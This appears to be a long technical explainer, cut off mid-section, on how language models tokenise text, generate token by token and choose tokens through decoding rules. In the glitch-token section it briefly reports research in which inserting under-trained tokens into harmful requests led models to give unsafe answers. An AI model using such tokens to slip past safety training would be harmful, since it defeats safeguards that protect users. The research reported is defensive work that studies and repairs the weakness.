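# Tokenisation and token-by-token generation in large language models, and what shapes their output

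## How a language model produces text

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens to predict the next one. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes. It is often a word, but sometimes part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. To generate text, the network scores every possible next token, a separate procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way.

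Generating text one token at a time is called autoregressive generation. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, describes modern language models as "by and large" autoregressive. One reason for the method's success, according to Dieleman, is that it breaks one hard task into many easier ones of the same kind, so the same weights (the numbers in the network that are set during training) can be used at every step.

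### One step, from text to a chosen token

A fixed program called the tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens and looks each one up in the vocabulary, the complete list of tokens the model can read or write. Most tokenisers would split "The weather today is cold and" into six tokens, one per word, and pass the network six whole numbers, such as 464, 6193, 1909, 318, 4692 and 290. The network receives these numbers instead of the letters. The *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of openly released models, lists vocabulary sizes from about 115,000 to 248,000 tokens for models of late 2026.

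Each number selects one row from the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest designs then add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The six vectors enter the transformer, the usual network design for language models, which is a stack of near-identical layers. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides each layer into two main computations, attention and a feed-forward network. Both add their result to the vector already at that position instead of replacing it. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state.

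Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. The network multiplies each position's vector by three trained matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j ≤ i of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)

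outputᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over j ≤ i

Here dₖ is the number of entries in the key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax then makes the weights sum to one. The condition j ≤ i, called the causal mask, prevents each position from receiving information from later ones. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the effect with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired", and to the road if it continues "was too wide". Neither ending is available at the position of "it", so a sensible hidden state there draws on both nouns. A layer runs many of these attention computations in parallel, each with its own matrices, so it can track several relations at once.

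The feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, using the same weights at every position, and the results go to the next layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers and about 175 billion weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a far larger network with only 40 layers. GLM-5.4, a model in the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for each token, so the number of layers alone doesn't give its depth.

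One run of the network over the context is a forward pass. At its end only the last position matters for generation, the one above "and". The network multiplies that position's final vector by an unembedding matrix and gets one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This example uses a vocabulary of only four tokens to keep the sum short. The last column of the table relates to training and is discussed later.

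| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | −log p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| overcast | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| wet | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.12 | 2.11 |
| purple | −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The exponentials add up to about 13.65, and dividing each one by that total gives the token's probability. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all four logits would change nothing. The half-point gap between "grey" and "overcast" makes "grey" about 1.65 times as likely. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so a procedure that draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will still produce "purple", a poor continuation, about once in a hundred tries.

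The network outputs this next-token distribution, and a separate, usually much simpler program chooses a token from it. This step is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "grey". Sampling draws a token at random from the distribution, usually after adjusting the probabilities.

The chosen token goes on the end of the context, and the next forward pass starts from "The weather today is cold and grey". One added token can change the distribution a great deal. In an illustration from a later draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the prompt "So long and thanks for". Once "all" is in the context, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

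The vocabulary also contains a stop token, which has a logit like any other token, and generation ends when decoding picks it. Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* lists two cruder ways to end generation: a cap on the number of tokens and a preset string that the surrounding software checks for. When neither of these ends the text, the length of an answer depends on the same token-by-token predictions as its content.

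### The chain rule and the training loss

The loop gives a probability to every whole text as well as to every next token. By the chain rule of probability,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, the product over t of p(xₜ | x before t). Suppose that after "grey" the model gives a full stop 0.6, and after the full stop gives the stop token 0.5. Then the probability that plain sampling completes the prompt with "grey." and ends there is 0.54 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.16.

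The chain rule holds for any probability distribution over texts, so writing from left to right does not in itself exclude any distribution. A given network can still get the individual conditional probabilities wrong.

Training works on those factors. Developers take existing text, have the network predict each token from the ones before it, and compute the average loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x before t)

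The last column of the table shows the loss at one position for each possible next token. It is 0.61 if the training text continues with "grey" and 4.61 if it continues with "purple". Taking logarithms turns the chain rule's product into a sum, so n times L is −log p of the whole text, and lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the training text. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. The derivative of the loss at one position with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if it was the true token. Gradient descent pushes each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. If "grey" is the true token, its logit gets an upward push of 0.46, and "overcast", "wet" and "purple" get downward pushes of 0.33, 0.12 and 0.01.

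The loss has no term for truth or helpfulness. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a network can still learn a lot by minimising it, including arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is" and literary history from a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own*. It can also learn to associate professors with men from many sentences like "The professor said that he".

Training runs much faster than generation because the full text already exists. The causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens, so one forward pass can predict the next token at every position. In training, the context is always the real text up to that point, an arrangement called teacher forcing, whereas in generation it increasingly consists of tokens the model produced.

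### Fixed weights and a growing context

A model's weights don't change while it is in use. There is no true next token to compare a prediction with, so there is no loss to reduce, and the operator normally serves many users from the same weights. A developer may later train on conversations, but this produces a new version of the model. According to Jurafsky and Martin, prompting changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers in a forward pass. Two conversations with the same model version differ because of their contexts, the decoding, or small rounding differences in the hardware.

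A model with fixed weights can still use new information, because its weights encode procedures that operate on whatever the context contains. A well-known small example is the induction head, a pattern of attention that Jurafsky and Martin describe. When the current token has appeared earlier in the context, the induction head finds that occurrence and raises the logit of the token that followed it. This can let the model correctly reproduce a made-up name a page after it appeared at the top of the prompt, even though no training text contained the name.

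The generation loop only appends tokens. If sampling picks "purple", the next forward pass computes what tends to follow "cold and purple", and the model cannot remove the word. It may write a correction, but the wrong word remains in the context for every later prediction. Software outside the loop can discard a draft and start again. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small drafting component propose several tokens, which the main model checks together. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses this method, and the drafted tokens that fail the check never enter the output.

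Some models do not generate text one token at a time. Diffusion language models start from noise and refine a stretch of text over several passes, and according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* they can correct errors as they generate. Mercury 2 is a commercial example, covered in The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. Flennerhag's *DiffusionGemma* presents a Google model that writes whole blocks at once, up to four times faster, but calls the company's autoregressive Gemma 4 models the standard for high-quality output. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Mandt, 2026) reports a design that produces several mutually consistent tokens per forward pass. A version with 1.3 billion weights matched or beat an identically trained autoregressive model on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests and ran 2.3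 to 5.7 times faster. This is a strong result at a small scale, since the largest network in the paper has 3 billion weights, compared with 552 billion in the main network of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

A language model can generate each new token without recomputing earlier positions, because the causal mask makes the keys and values at a position depend only on that position and earlier ones. A new token at the end leaves them unchanged, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and computes only the new position. For a six-token prompt and a hundred-token answer, this reduces the total number of positions processed from 5,550 to 105. Engineers therefore distinguish prefill, which processes the whole prompt at once, from decode, which adds tokens one at a time.

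The cache takes up more memory with every token of context. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a million tokens its larger model needs a tenth of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The system also keeps caches on disk so that requests with the same opening, such as a long set of standing instructions, can reuse them. In the successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the part of the cache that grows with the context takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. In a plain transformer, the cache speeds up generation without changing the result. Some newer ways of saving memory are approximate. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores the cache at very low numerical precision and rebuilds part of it inexactly, and its developers measured a marginal loss in quality.

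### From base model to assistant

A language model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. The training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of it. The first is more next-token training, on instructions paired with good responses. The second raises the probability of responses people preferred over ones they rejected. Developers sometimes release separate versions of a model from different stages. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes a 12-billion-weight model released in base, instruct and thinking versions. The thinking version writes out its working, known as reasoning tokens, before its answer.

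An assistant still receives a single sequence of tokens. A chat template structures this sequence with special tokens that mark where the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and the model's reply begin. A user who asks about the capital of France sees only the question, but the context also contains a system prompt. This may be one sentence telling the model to be concise and correct, or 1,700 words, as with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model generates its reply one token at a time after the last marker.

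### What the output depends on

A language model's output depends on the tokeniser, which defines the units of text; the weights, which turn a context into probabilities for the next token; the decoding method, which uses those probabilities to choose each token; and the prompt, including the parts a user never sees. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model what to refuse and how to behave. It acts through the weights, but its effects are distinctive enough to study separately. Tools can also add text to the context. The model writes a tool call in a set format, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the context like any other tokens.

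Researchers study these influences using different kinds of evidence. When developers publish a tokeniser or decoding rule, anyone can work out exactly what it does to a given string or set of probabilities, but not what the network will compute. Mathematical results apply to every model that meets their assumptions, but real models may not. Training experiments compare two models that differ in one respect, such as the tokeniser. They provide the clearest test of cause, but they are expensive, so most of the models are small.

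Prompt experiments are easy to run and work even on models whose weights are secret. They can show that a change of wording alters the output, but seldom how. To find that out, researchers need access to the model's hidden states, which they can read with simple classifiers or alter during computation to see whether the output changes too. Comparing a model before and after safety training shows the combined effect of the training, but rarely which part of it caused a particular change. Observing deployed systems comes closest to studying ordinary use but offers the least control, since an outsider usually cannot see the full context, the decoding settings or even which version of the model replied.

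## What the rules of tokenisers show

Many developers publish their tokenisers. Others keep theirs private but let customers count the tokens in a text, and even those counts are informative.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most modern tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress files. His method finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes, replaces every occurrence with an unused symbol, records the replacement in a table and repeats. In "aaabdaaabac" the most frequent pair is "aa". Replacing it with Z gives "ZabdZabac", replacing "ab" with Y gives "ZYdZYac", and replacing "ZY" with X gives "XdXac". This shortens the string from eleven symbols to five, and undoing the replacements in reverse order restores the original.

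Developers of language models want a useful vocabulary more than the smallest possible file. They run the procedure on a large sample of text, add each merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and stop when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. They save the merges in order so that the tokeniser can apply them to new text.

Suppose the sample contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The starting tokens are the ten different letters in these words.

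| Step | Pair merged | Count | The four words after the merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

At step 1 the pair s + t also has a count of nine, and at step 3 o + w also has seven. In this example, ties go to the pair that comes first in the text. Each merge changes the counts for the next one. The pair w + e starts with eight occurrences, in "lower" and "newest", but the first merge joins the "e" after the "w" in "newest" to the "s", leaving only two. Three more merges would turn "newest" into a single token, while "widest", which is half as common, would still be split into several tokens.

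The word "lowest" isn't in the sample. The tokeniser starts from its six letters and applies the four merges in order, which gives l o w es t, then l o w est, then lo w est, and finally [low][est]. Here BPE separated the stem from the ending using only counts, but it often splits words in worse places. In an example from Lennart Finke, a statistics student at ETH, OpenAI's tokeniser splits " pseudocode" into " pseud" and "ocode".

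### Splitting, bytes and special tokens

Before merging, most tokenisers cut the text into chunks such as words, runs of digits and punctuation marks. Merges never cross chunk boundaries, which is why the example could treat its sample as a list of words with counts. Without this rule, BPE would use up vocabulary entries on "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". The space before a word normally belongs to the word's chunk, so the token in the middle of a sentence is " cold", not "cold". *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenisers, relaxes the rule for the last 10% of the vocabulary and lets tokens span several words.

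A vocabulary built from letters cannot represent a character that was missing from the sample. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten open models that illustrate the two usual solutions. The tokenisers of the Llama, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek models start from the 256 possible bytes, so they can encode any text. Those of the Gemma and Mistral models start from characters and fall back on bytes for any character outside the vocabulary. In the standard UTF-8 encoding, "é" takes two bytes and most emoji take four, so a model may need several steps to write one rare symbol. If generation stops partway through, the bytes written so far don't form a valid character.

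Developers add special tokens, such as the stop token and the markers in a chat template, to the vocabulary by hand rather than through merges. For example, OpenAI says that the tokeniser for gpt-oss, the models whose weights it released in 2025, extends GPT-4o's tokeniser with tokens for a new chat format and has 201,088 entries in total. If a user types the characters that spell a special token's name, properly configured software encodes them as ordinary text.

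The main alternative to BPE is the unigram method, which Taku Kudo introduced in 2018. It starts with a very large list of candidate tokens, estimates a probability for each, and repeatedly discards the candidates whose removal least reduces the probability of the sample. To split a word, it multiplies the probabilities of the pieces and takes the split with the highest product. If "low" has probability 0.05, "est" 0.04, "lo" 0.02 and "west" 0.03, then "lowest" scores 0.002 as [low][est] and 0.0006 as [lo][west], so the method chooses the first split. BPE instead applies its merges in order, without comparing whole splits.

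### What the network receives

The tokeniser works on exact strings, so "cold", " cold", "Cold" and " Cold" are four different inputs, and a common word often has a separate vocabulary entry for each form. The ID numbers of these entries are no more alike than those of unrelated words, so the model has to learn from text that the forms mean nearly the same thing. A space left at the end of a prompt can also cause trouble, because the most natural next token would have begun with that space.

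The number for " cold" in the first section's example, 4692, doesn't indicate that the word contains a "c" or has four letters. A model can still learn spellings from training text that contains misspellings, abbreviations and words written out letter by letter. Tang and colleagues asked each of ten models to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Each model did all three correctly for between 80.5% and 88.1% of its tokens. So, at least for single tokens, training makes up for most of the information about spelling and length that token numbers lack.

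The tokens that make up a number depend heavily on the splitting rule. GPT-4 and Llama 3 split a run of digits into groups of up to three from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, and 1234 becomes 123 and 4. The token "123" stands for a different quantity in each number. Written as 12,345, the first number becomes 12, a comma and 345, which matches place value better. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 give every digit its own token, which makes numbers longer but keeps their structure regular. Later training experiments have measured how much such choices affect arithmetic.

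A string usually has many possible tokenisations. With the 14 tokens from the worked example, there are three ways to write "low" (l o w, lo w and low) and three ways to write "est", so there are nine ways to write "lowest". The tokeniser always returns [low][est], the canonical tokenisation, and training text normally comes in this form. The model can still generate the others. For example, it can produce "low" followed by "e", "s" and "t", and the reader sees the same word. If the software then stores the conversation as text and tokenises it again for the next turn, the model receives [low][est] instead of the tokens it generated. The chain rule gives the probability of a single token sequence, so the probability of the text is the sum over every sequence that spells it.

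### Glitch tokens

The worked example also shows how merging can leave unused tokens in a vocabulary, a well-known fault. The vocabulary has 14 entries, but after four merges the sample uses only eight of them. Every "es" has become part of "est" and every "lo" part of "low", and the letters l, o, s and t no longer occur alone. A network trained on this sample would never receive those six tokens. Real vocabularies can also have unused entries because developers may build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that was frequent in the first may be almost absent from the second.

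Training changes a token's row in the embedding matrix only when the token appears in the input. If it never does, the row keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training method steadily reduces all weights. On the output side, the derivative of the loss shows that at each position, training slightly lowers the score of every token except the true next one. Unused tokens only ever have their scores lowered, so their output rows all drift in roughly the same direction.

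When a user's prompt contains such a token, the network works with a vector that carries little or no information about the string. Researchers call these entries glitch tokens, and they can produce strange output. In the best-known case, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered "Distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, the software developer Willison described GPT-4 reading that string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string, including its leading space, is a single token. It may come from the name of a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a counting forum, which would explain why it was frequent enough to get its own token.

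Unused tokens have similar vectors, so researchers can look for them by that similarity. *MUTANT* added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data, averaged their vectors, and listed the real tokens closest to that average as candidates. A small model with ordinary BPE had far more candidates than one whose tokeniser switched to multi-word tokens for the last tenth of its vocabulary. This makes sense because the last merges of ordinary BPE produce the rarest fragments. However, a token near the average may still work normally.

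Models from 2025 still had glitch tokens. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analysed the output matrix of gpt-oss-120b without running the model and found a known glitch token, a Chinese string that roughly means "plant encyclopaedia guide". The strongest pattern in the output matrix of Gemma-2-2B consisted of old English spellings with the long s, such as "itſelf", which Miyashita took as evidence that the training data contained many historical documents. The pattern could also mean that these tokens were rare in training, since rare tokens also end up with similar vectors.

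In *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, Finke (2025) used the lengths of embedding vectors in gpt-oss as clues to which strings OpenAI had trained on, and presented evidence that GPT-5's training data included phrases from adult websites. A commenter objected that many factors affect a vector's length and that only controlled experiments could separate them. The objection is reasonable when conclusions are drawn from lengths alone.

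The broadest recent evidence comes from three tests that Tang and colleagues ran on several models from 2026. The table gives the share of each vocabulary that failed at least one test and the share that failed the simplest test, which was to repeat the token exactly.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Failed any test | Failed to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 19.5% | 9.6% |
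| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 18.4% | 9.0% |

Tang and colleagues use a broad definition of glitch token that covers every token in the third column. Some of these tokens fail only the character count, and a model may fail to repeat half of a Chinese character or a run of spaces for reasons unrelated to training. The fourth column is a better guide to under-training, but it isn't a count of under-trained tokens either. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, as do the two Gemma models, and in each pair the smaller model has more failures. The tokeniser alone therefore doesn't determine which tokens fail.

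The repair experiments show more directly that the choice of tokens matters. The first step was to delete the merge rules that produce the failing tokens, so that the tokeniser would return smaller pieces. This fixed 37% of the failures in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it raised the total number of failures in both, because some failing tokens are needed to build tokens that work. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" from one token into three, and it then failed the tests.

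GlitchPatch searches for a different sequence of tokens that spells the same characters as a failing token and that the model handles well, then substitutes it in the input. This repaired 85% of the failures on average, without changing the merge rules or the model's weights. For example, one model took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts, although it correctly identified "fort awesome", with a space, as an icon library. With the replacement tokens, it gave the relevant answer for the original string too. When the researchers inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them before the repair and 6.1% after it.

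For closed models, the evidence from 2026 is thin. Tang and colleagues name Claude Opus 5 as a model with glitch tokens, citing *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026). That post describes a different problem, in which the phrase "see the below", followed by a dash on its own line, made the model continue the user's message as a base model would. A poorly trained token is an unlikely cause because all the words in the phrase are common.

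### Vocabulary size and language

A larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens, but every entry needs its own row of weights. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,304 numbers, according to Miyashita, so its embedding matrix has about 590 million weights, more than a fifth of the model's total. A matrix of about the same size is a tiny fraction of gpt-oss-120b, so a large vocabulary adds proportionally less to a large model. Mistral-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 entries is now small compared with Gemma 4's 262,144.

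Languages compete for these entries. BPE creates tokens for strings that are frequent in the sample, so a language with little text in it gets few long tokens and needs more tokens to express the same thing. Won, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *TREX*, measured this by training tokenisers on different mixtures of 19 languages and counting tokens relative to GPT-4o's tokeniser. With equal amounts of every language, Hungarian text needed 0.69 times as many tokens as under GPT-4o's tokeniser. With a mixture modelled on GPT-4o's, it needed 1.20 times as many, an increase of 74%, while Russian text needed 12% fewer tokens than with the equal mixture. The average over all languages hardly changed, from 0.888 to 0.883, so an average can hide large changes for individual languages.

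These effects are unusually easy to predict. Won and colleagues trained 512 small tokenisers on random mixtures and fitted a statistical model to the results. It predicted the token counts of new mixtures with an average error of about 2%. Mixtures that did well for small tokenisers also did well for large ones, so a developer can compare millions of mixtures with little computation before building the real tokeniser.

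### Claude's new tokeniser

Anthropic changed its tokeniser with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It said the new one "improves how the model processes text" and that the same input would take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Anthropic again announced a new tokeniser with Sonnet 5 in June, saying it would produce about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's for the same text. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, Willison (2026) ran the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in three languages and a long Python file through Anthropic's token counter.

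| Text | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 1.42 |
| Declaration, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 1.33 |
| Declaration, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1.01 |
| Python code | 44,014 | 56,113 | 1.27 |

Willison also counted the same texts for Opus 4.7. Each count was five or six tokens higher than for Sonnet 5, whether the text had 3,000 tokens or 56,000. This constant difference suggests that the two models share a tokeniser but have slightly different fixed wrappers around the text. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* supports this by referring to a single tokeniser for "Claude 4.7 and later models". Anthropic also confirms that the Fable and Mythos models, from version 5 to 5.2, use the same tokeniser.

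The English result is not the only one above the upper end of Anthropic's range. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026), the system prompt of Opus 4.7 took 7,335 tokens, against 5,039 for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46. The change also narrowed the gap between languages, by raising the English count rather than lowering the Chinese one. The Chinese declaration took 42% more tokens than the English one under the old tokeniser, and the two are almost equal under the new one.

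Anthropic charges by the token, so the tokeniser affects the price of a text even when the listed price stays the same. Opus 4.7 kept Opus 4.6's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but Willison expected the same text to cost around 40% more. The total bill also depends on how much the model writes, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 used its tokens more efficiently on an internal coding test.

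Sonnet 5's listed price is $2 per million input tokens, a third less than Sonnet 4.6's $3. Anthropic had planned to raise it to $3 in September but, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), cancelled the increase. For the texts in the table, the cost of input fell by about 33% in Chinese, 11% in Spanish and 5.5% in English. Opus 5.5, released in September at $4 per million input tokens, has a listed price 20% lower than Opus 4.6's, but with 30% more tokens, a text that cost $5 with Opus 4.6 costs $5.20.

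The new tokeniser also reduces how much text fits into the context. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both accept a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* equates this with about 750,000 words for the older model and 555,000 for the newer one, a reduction of 26%. A token limit on the length of an answer also allows fewer words, so a limit that a developer set for an older model may now cut the answer off before it is complete.

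## What the rules for choosing the next token show

A decoding rule is usually a few lines of code. Given the logits and the settings, anyone can work out which tokens the rule allows and how likely it makes each one. No other step in generation allows such exact control, although it is control over tokens, not their meaning.

### Temperature and truncation

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Rounding differences on real servers can still change the answer, as a later section describes. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that methods which maximise probability produce bland, incoherent or endlessly repetitive text. Models were far weaker then, but most services still sample tokens at random, weighted by probability.

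The main setting in sampling is the temperature, T. The software divides every logit by T before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution as it is. Lower temperatures increase the ratios between tokens' probabilities, and higher ones reduce them. "Grey" is 2.7 times as likely as "overcast" at T = 0.5, 1.65 times at T = 1 and 1.3 times at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one, which is why greedy decoding is also called temperature zero. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the prompt "Once upon a time" leads to a kingdom with "a wise and just king" at temperature 0.3 and to rivers that "ran backwards" at 1.0.

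Truncation rules remove unlikely tokens and rescale the rest so that they again add up to one. Three are common:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p adds tokens in order of probability and stops once their total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token with p(i) ≥ m × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the top token and m is a fraction such as 0.05.

The table applies each rule to the four logits from the first section (2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −2.0).

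| Rule | grey | overcast | wet | purple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling, T = 1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| T = 2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 |

A real vocabulary contains many thousands of words as unsuitable as "purple". Each is very unlikely to be chosen, but their probabilities can add up. If each step had a 1% chance of producing such a word, a hundred-token answer would contain at least one about 63% of the time.

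The order of the operations also matters. Top-p at 0.8 keeps only "grey" and "overcast" at T = 1, but if the software first applies a temperature of 2, their probabilities add up to only 0.75, so top-p also keeps "wet". Min-p is equivalent to a limit on how far a token's logit may fall below the highest one. With m = 0.05, the limit is about 3 at T = 1 and 6 at T = 2, so min-p excludes "purple", whose logit is 4 below that of "grey", at the lower temperature but keeps it at the higher one.

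La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, measured how these settings affect correct answers. Typical default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0. La Rosa ran thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion weights at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, on school mathematics problems and ten-option exam questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the exam questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six models lost points because their text ran on to the token limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Post-training also affected the size of the loss. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Hermes-3-8B, which another developer trained from the same base model, lost 19.

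Truncation improved accuracy only where temperature had already lowered it. At a temperature of 1.3, every truncation rule improved the fragile models that La Rosa tried it on, and the best rule for each task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Among six models that kept their accuracy, no rule gained more than 3.3 points at 0.7 or 1.0, though 50 questions per task are too few to rule out a real gain of up to 9 points. The experiment also didn't cover open-ended writing, which these rules were originally designed for.

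### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p to produce varied text at high temperatures without losing coherence. In one example, a sentence about rainbows should end with the dispersion of "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98% at temperature 1 but only 34% at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", whereas min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

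They claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity. With the model Mistral 7B, they reported these scores on school mathematics problems:

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% |

At temperature 1.5, min-p is far better than top-p, but a user who wants correct answers would do better to lower the temperature to 0.7, where the two rules are about equal. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 24.6% with min-p at temperature 3 and 0.5% with top-p. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Min-p kept the model producing gradable answers at that temperature, but there is no sign that it preserved any knowledge.

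Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories for quality and diversity, and reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the original paper had left out the ratings for plain sampling, which made up a third of the total. They ran twelve comparisons between min-p and the other two methods. Five favoured min-p at the usual level of significance. After a correction for the number of tests, only one still did, which compared min-p with plain sampling on quality at temperature 3.

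Schaeffer and colleagues also reran the mathematics test on many small models, with up to a hundred combinations of settings for each rule. When they tried the same number of combinations for every rule, min-p's best score was no better than the others'. A second prompt format gave nearly the same result, with min-p ahead for two of twelve models. Nguyen and colleagues had also written that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p. They withdrew the figure after Schaeffer and colleagues asked about it, because it came from a text search for "min-p" that returned many false matches.

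Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and ran a second human study, and they keep their original conclusion in the current version of the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues say that in the second study, min-p beat the other methods only in conditions where every method scored below its own best. The two groups still disagree, partly about what to compare. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing rules at a fixed temperature because users often choose one and keep it, while Schaeffer and colleagues compare the best result each rule can reach. La Rosa's results are consistent with both findings, and the combined evidence supports min-p as a safeguard at high temperatures but not as a general improvement.

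### Constrained decoding

Software that reads a model's output often needs an exact format, such as JSON, a common way of writing structured data. Constrained decoding can guarantee one. At each step a checking program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, and the software sets the probability of all the others to zero:

q(i) = p(i) / Z if token i is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If a weather form accepts only "wet" and "purple", "wet" gets 0.92 and "purple" gets 0.08, about eight times its original probability. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a feature that lets developers use this method with Claude. The feature guarantees that every required field is present and has the right type, but not that the values are correct.

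Dividing by Z at each step also changes the relative probabilities of whole texts. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the format requires exactly one 1. The valid texts are 001, 010 and 100. The model considers them equally likely, so each should have a probability of 1/3. Under constrained decoding, however, the first digit is still 1 half the time, and the rest must then be 00. So 100 gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. In general, the probability of a valid text becomes

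q(text) = p(text) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

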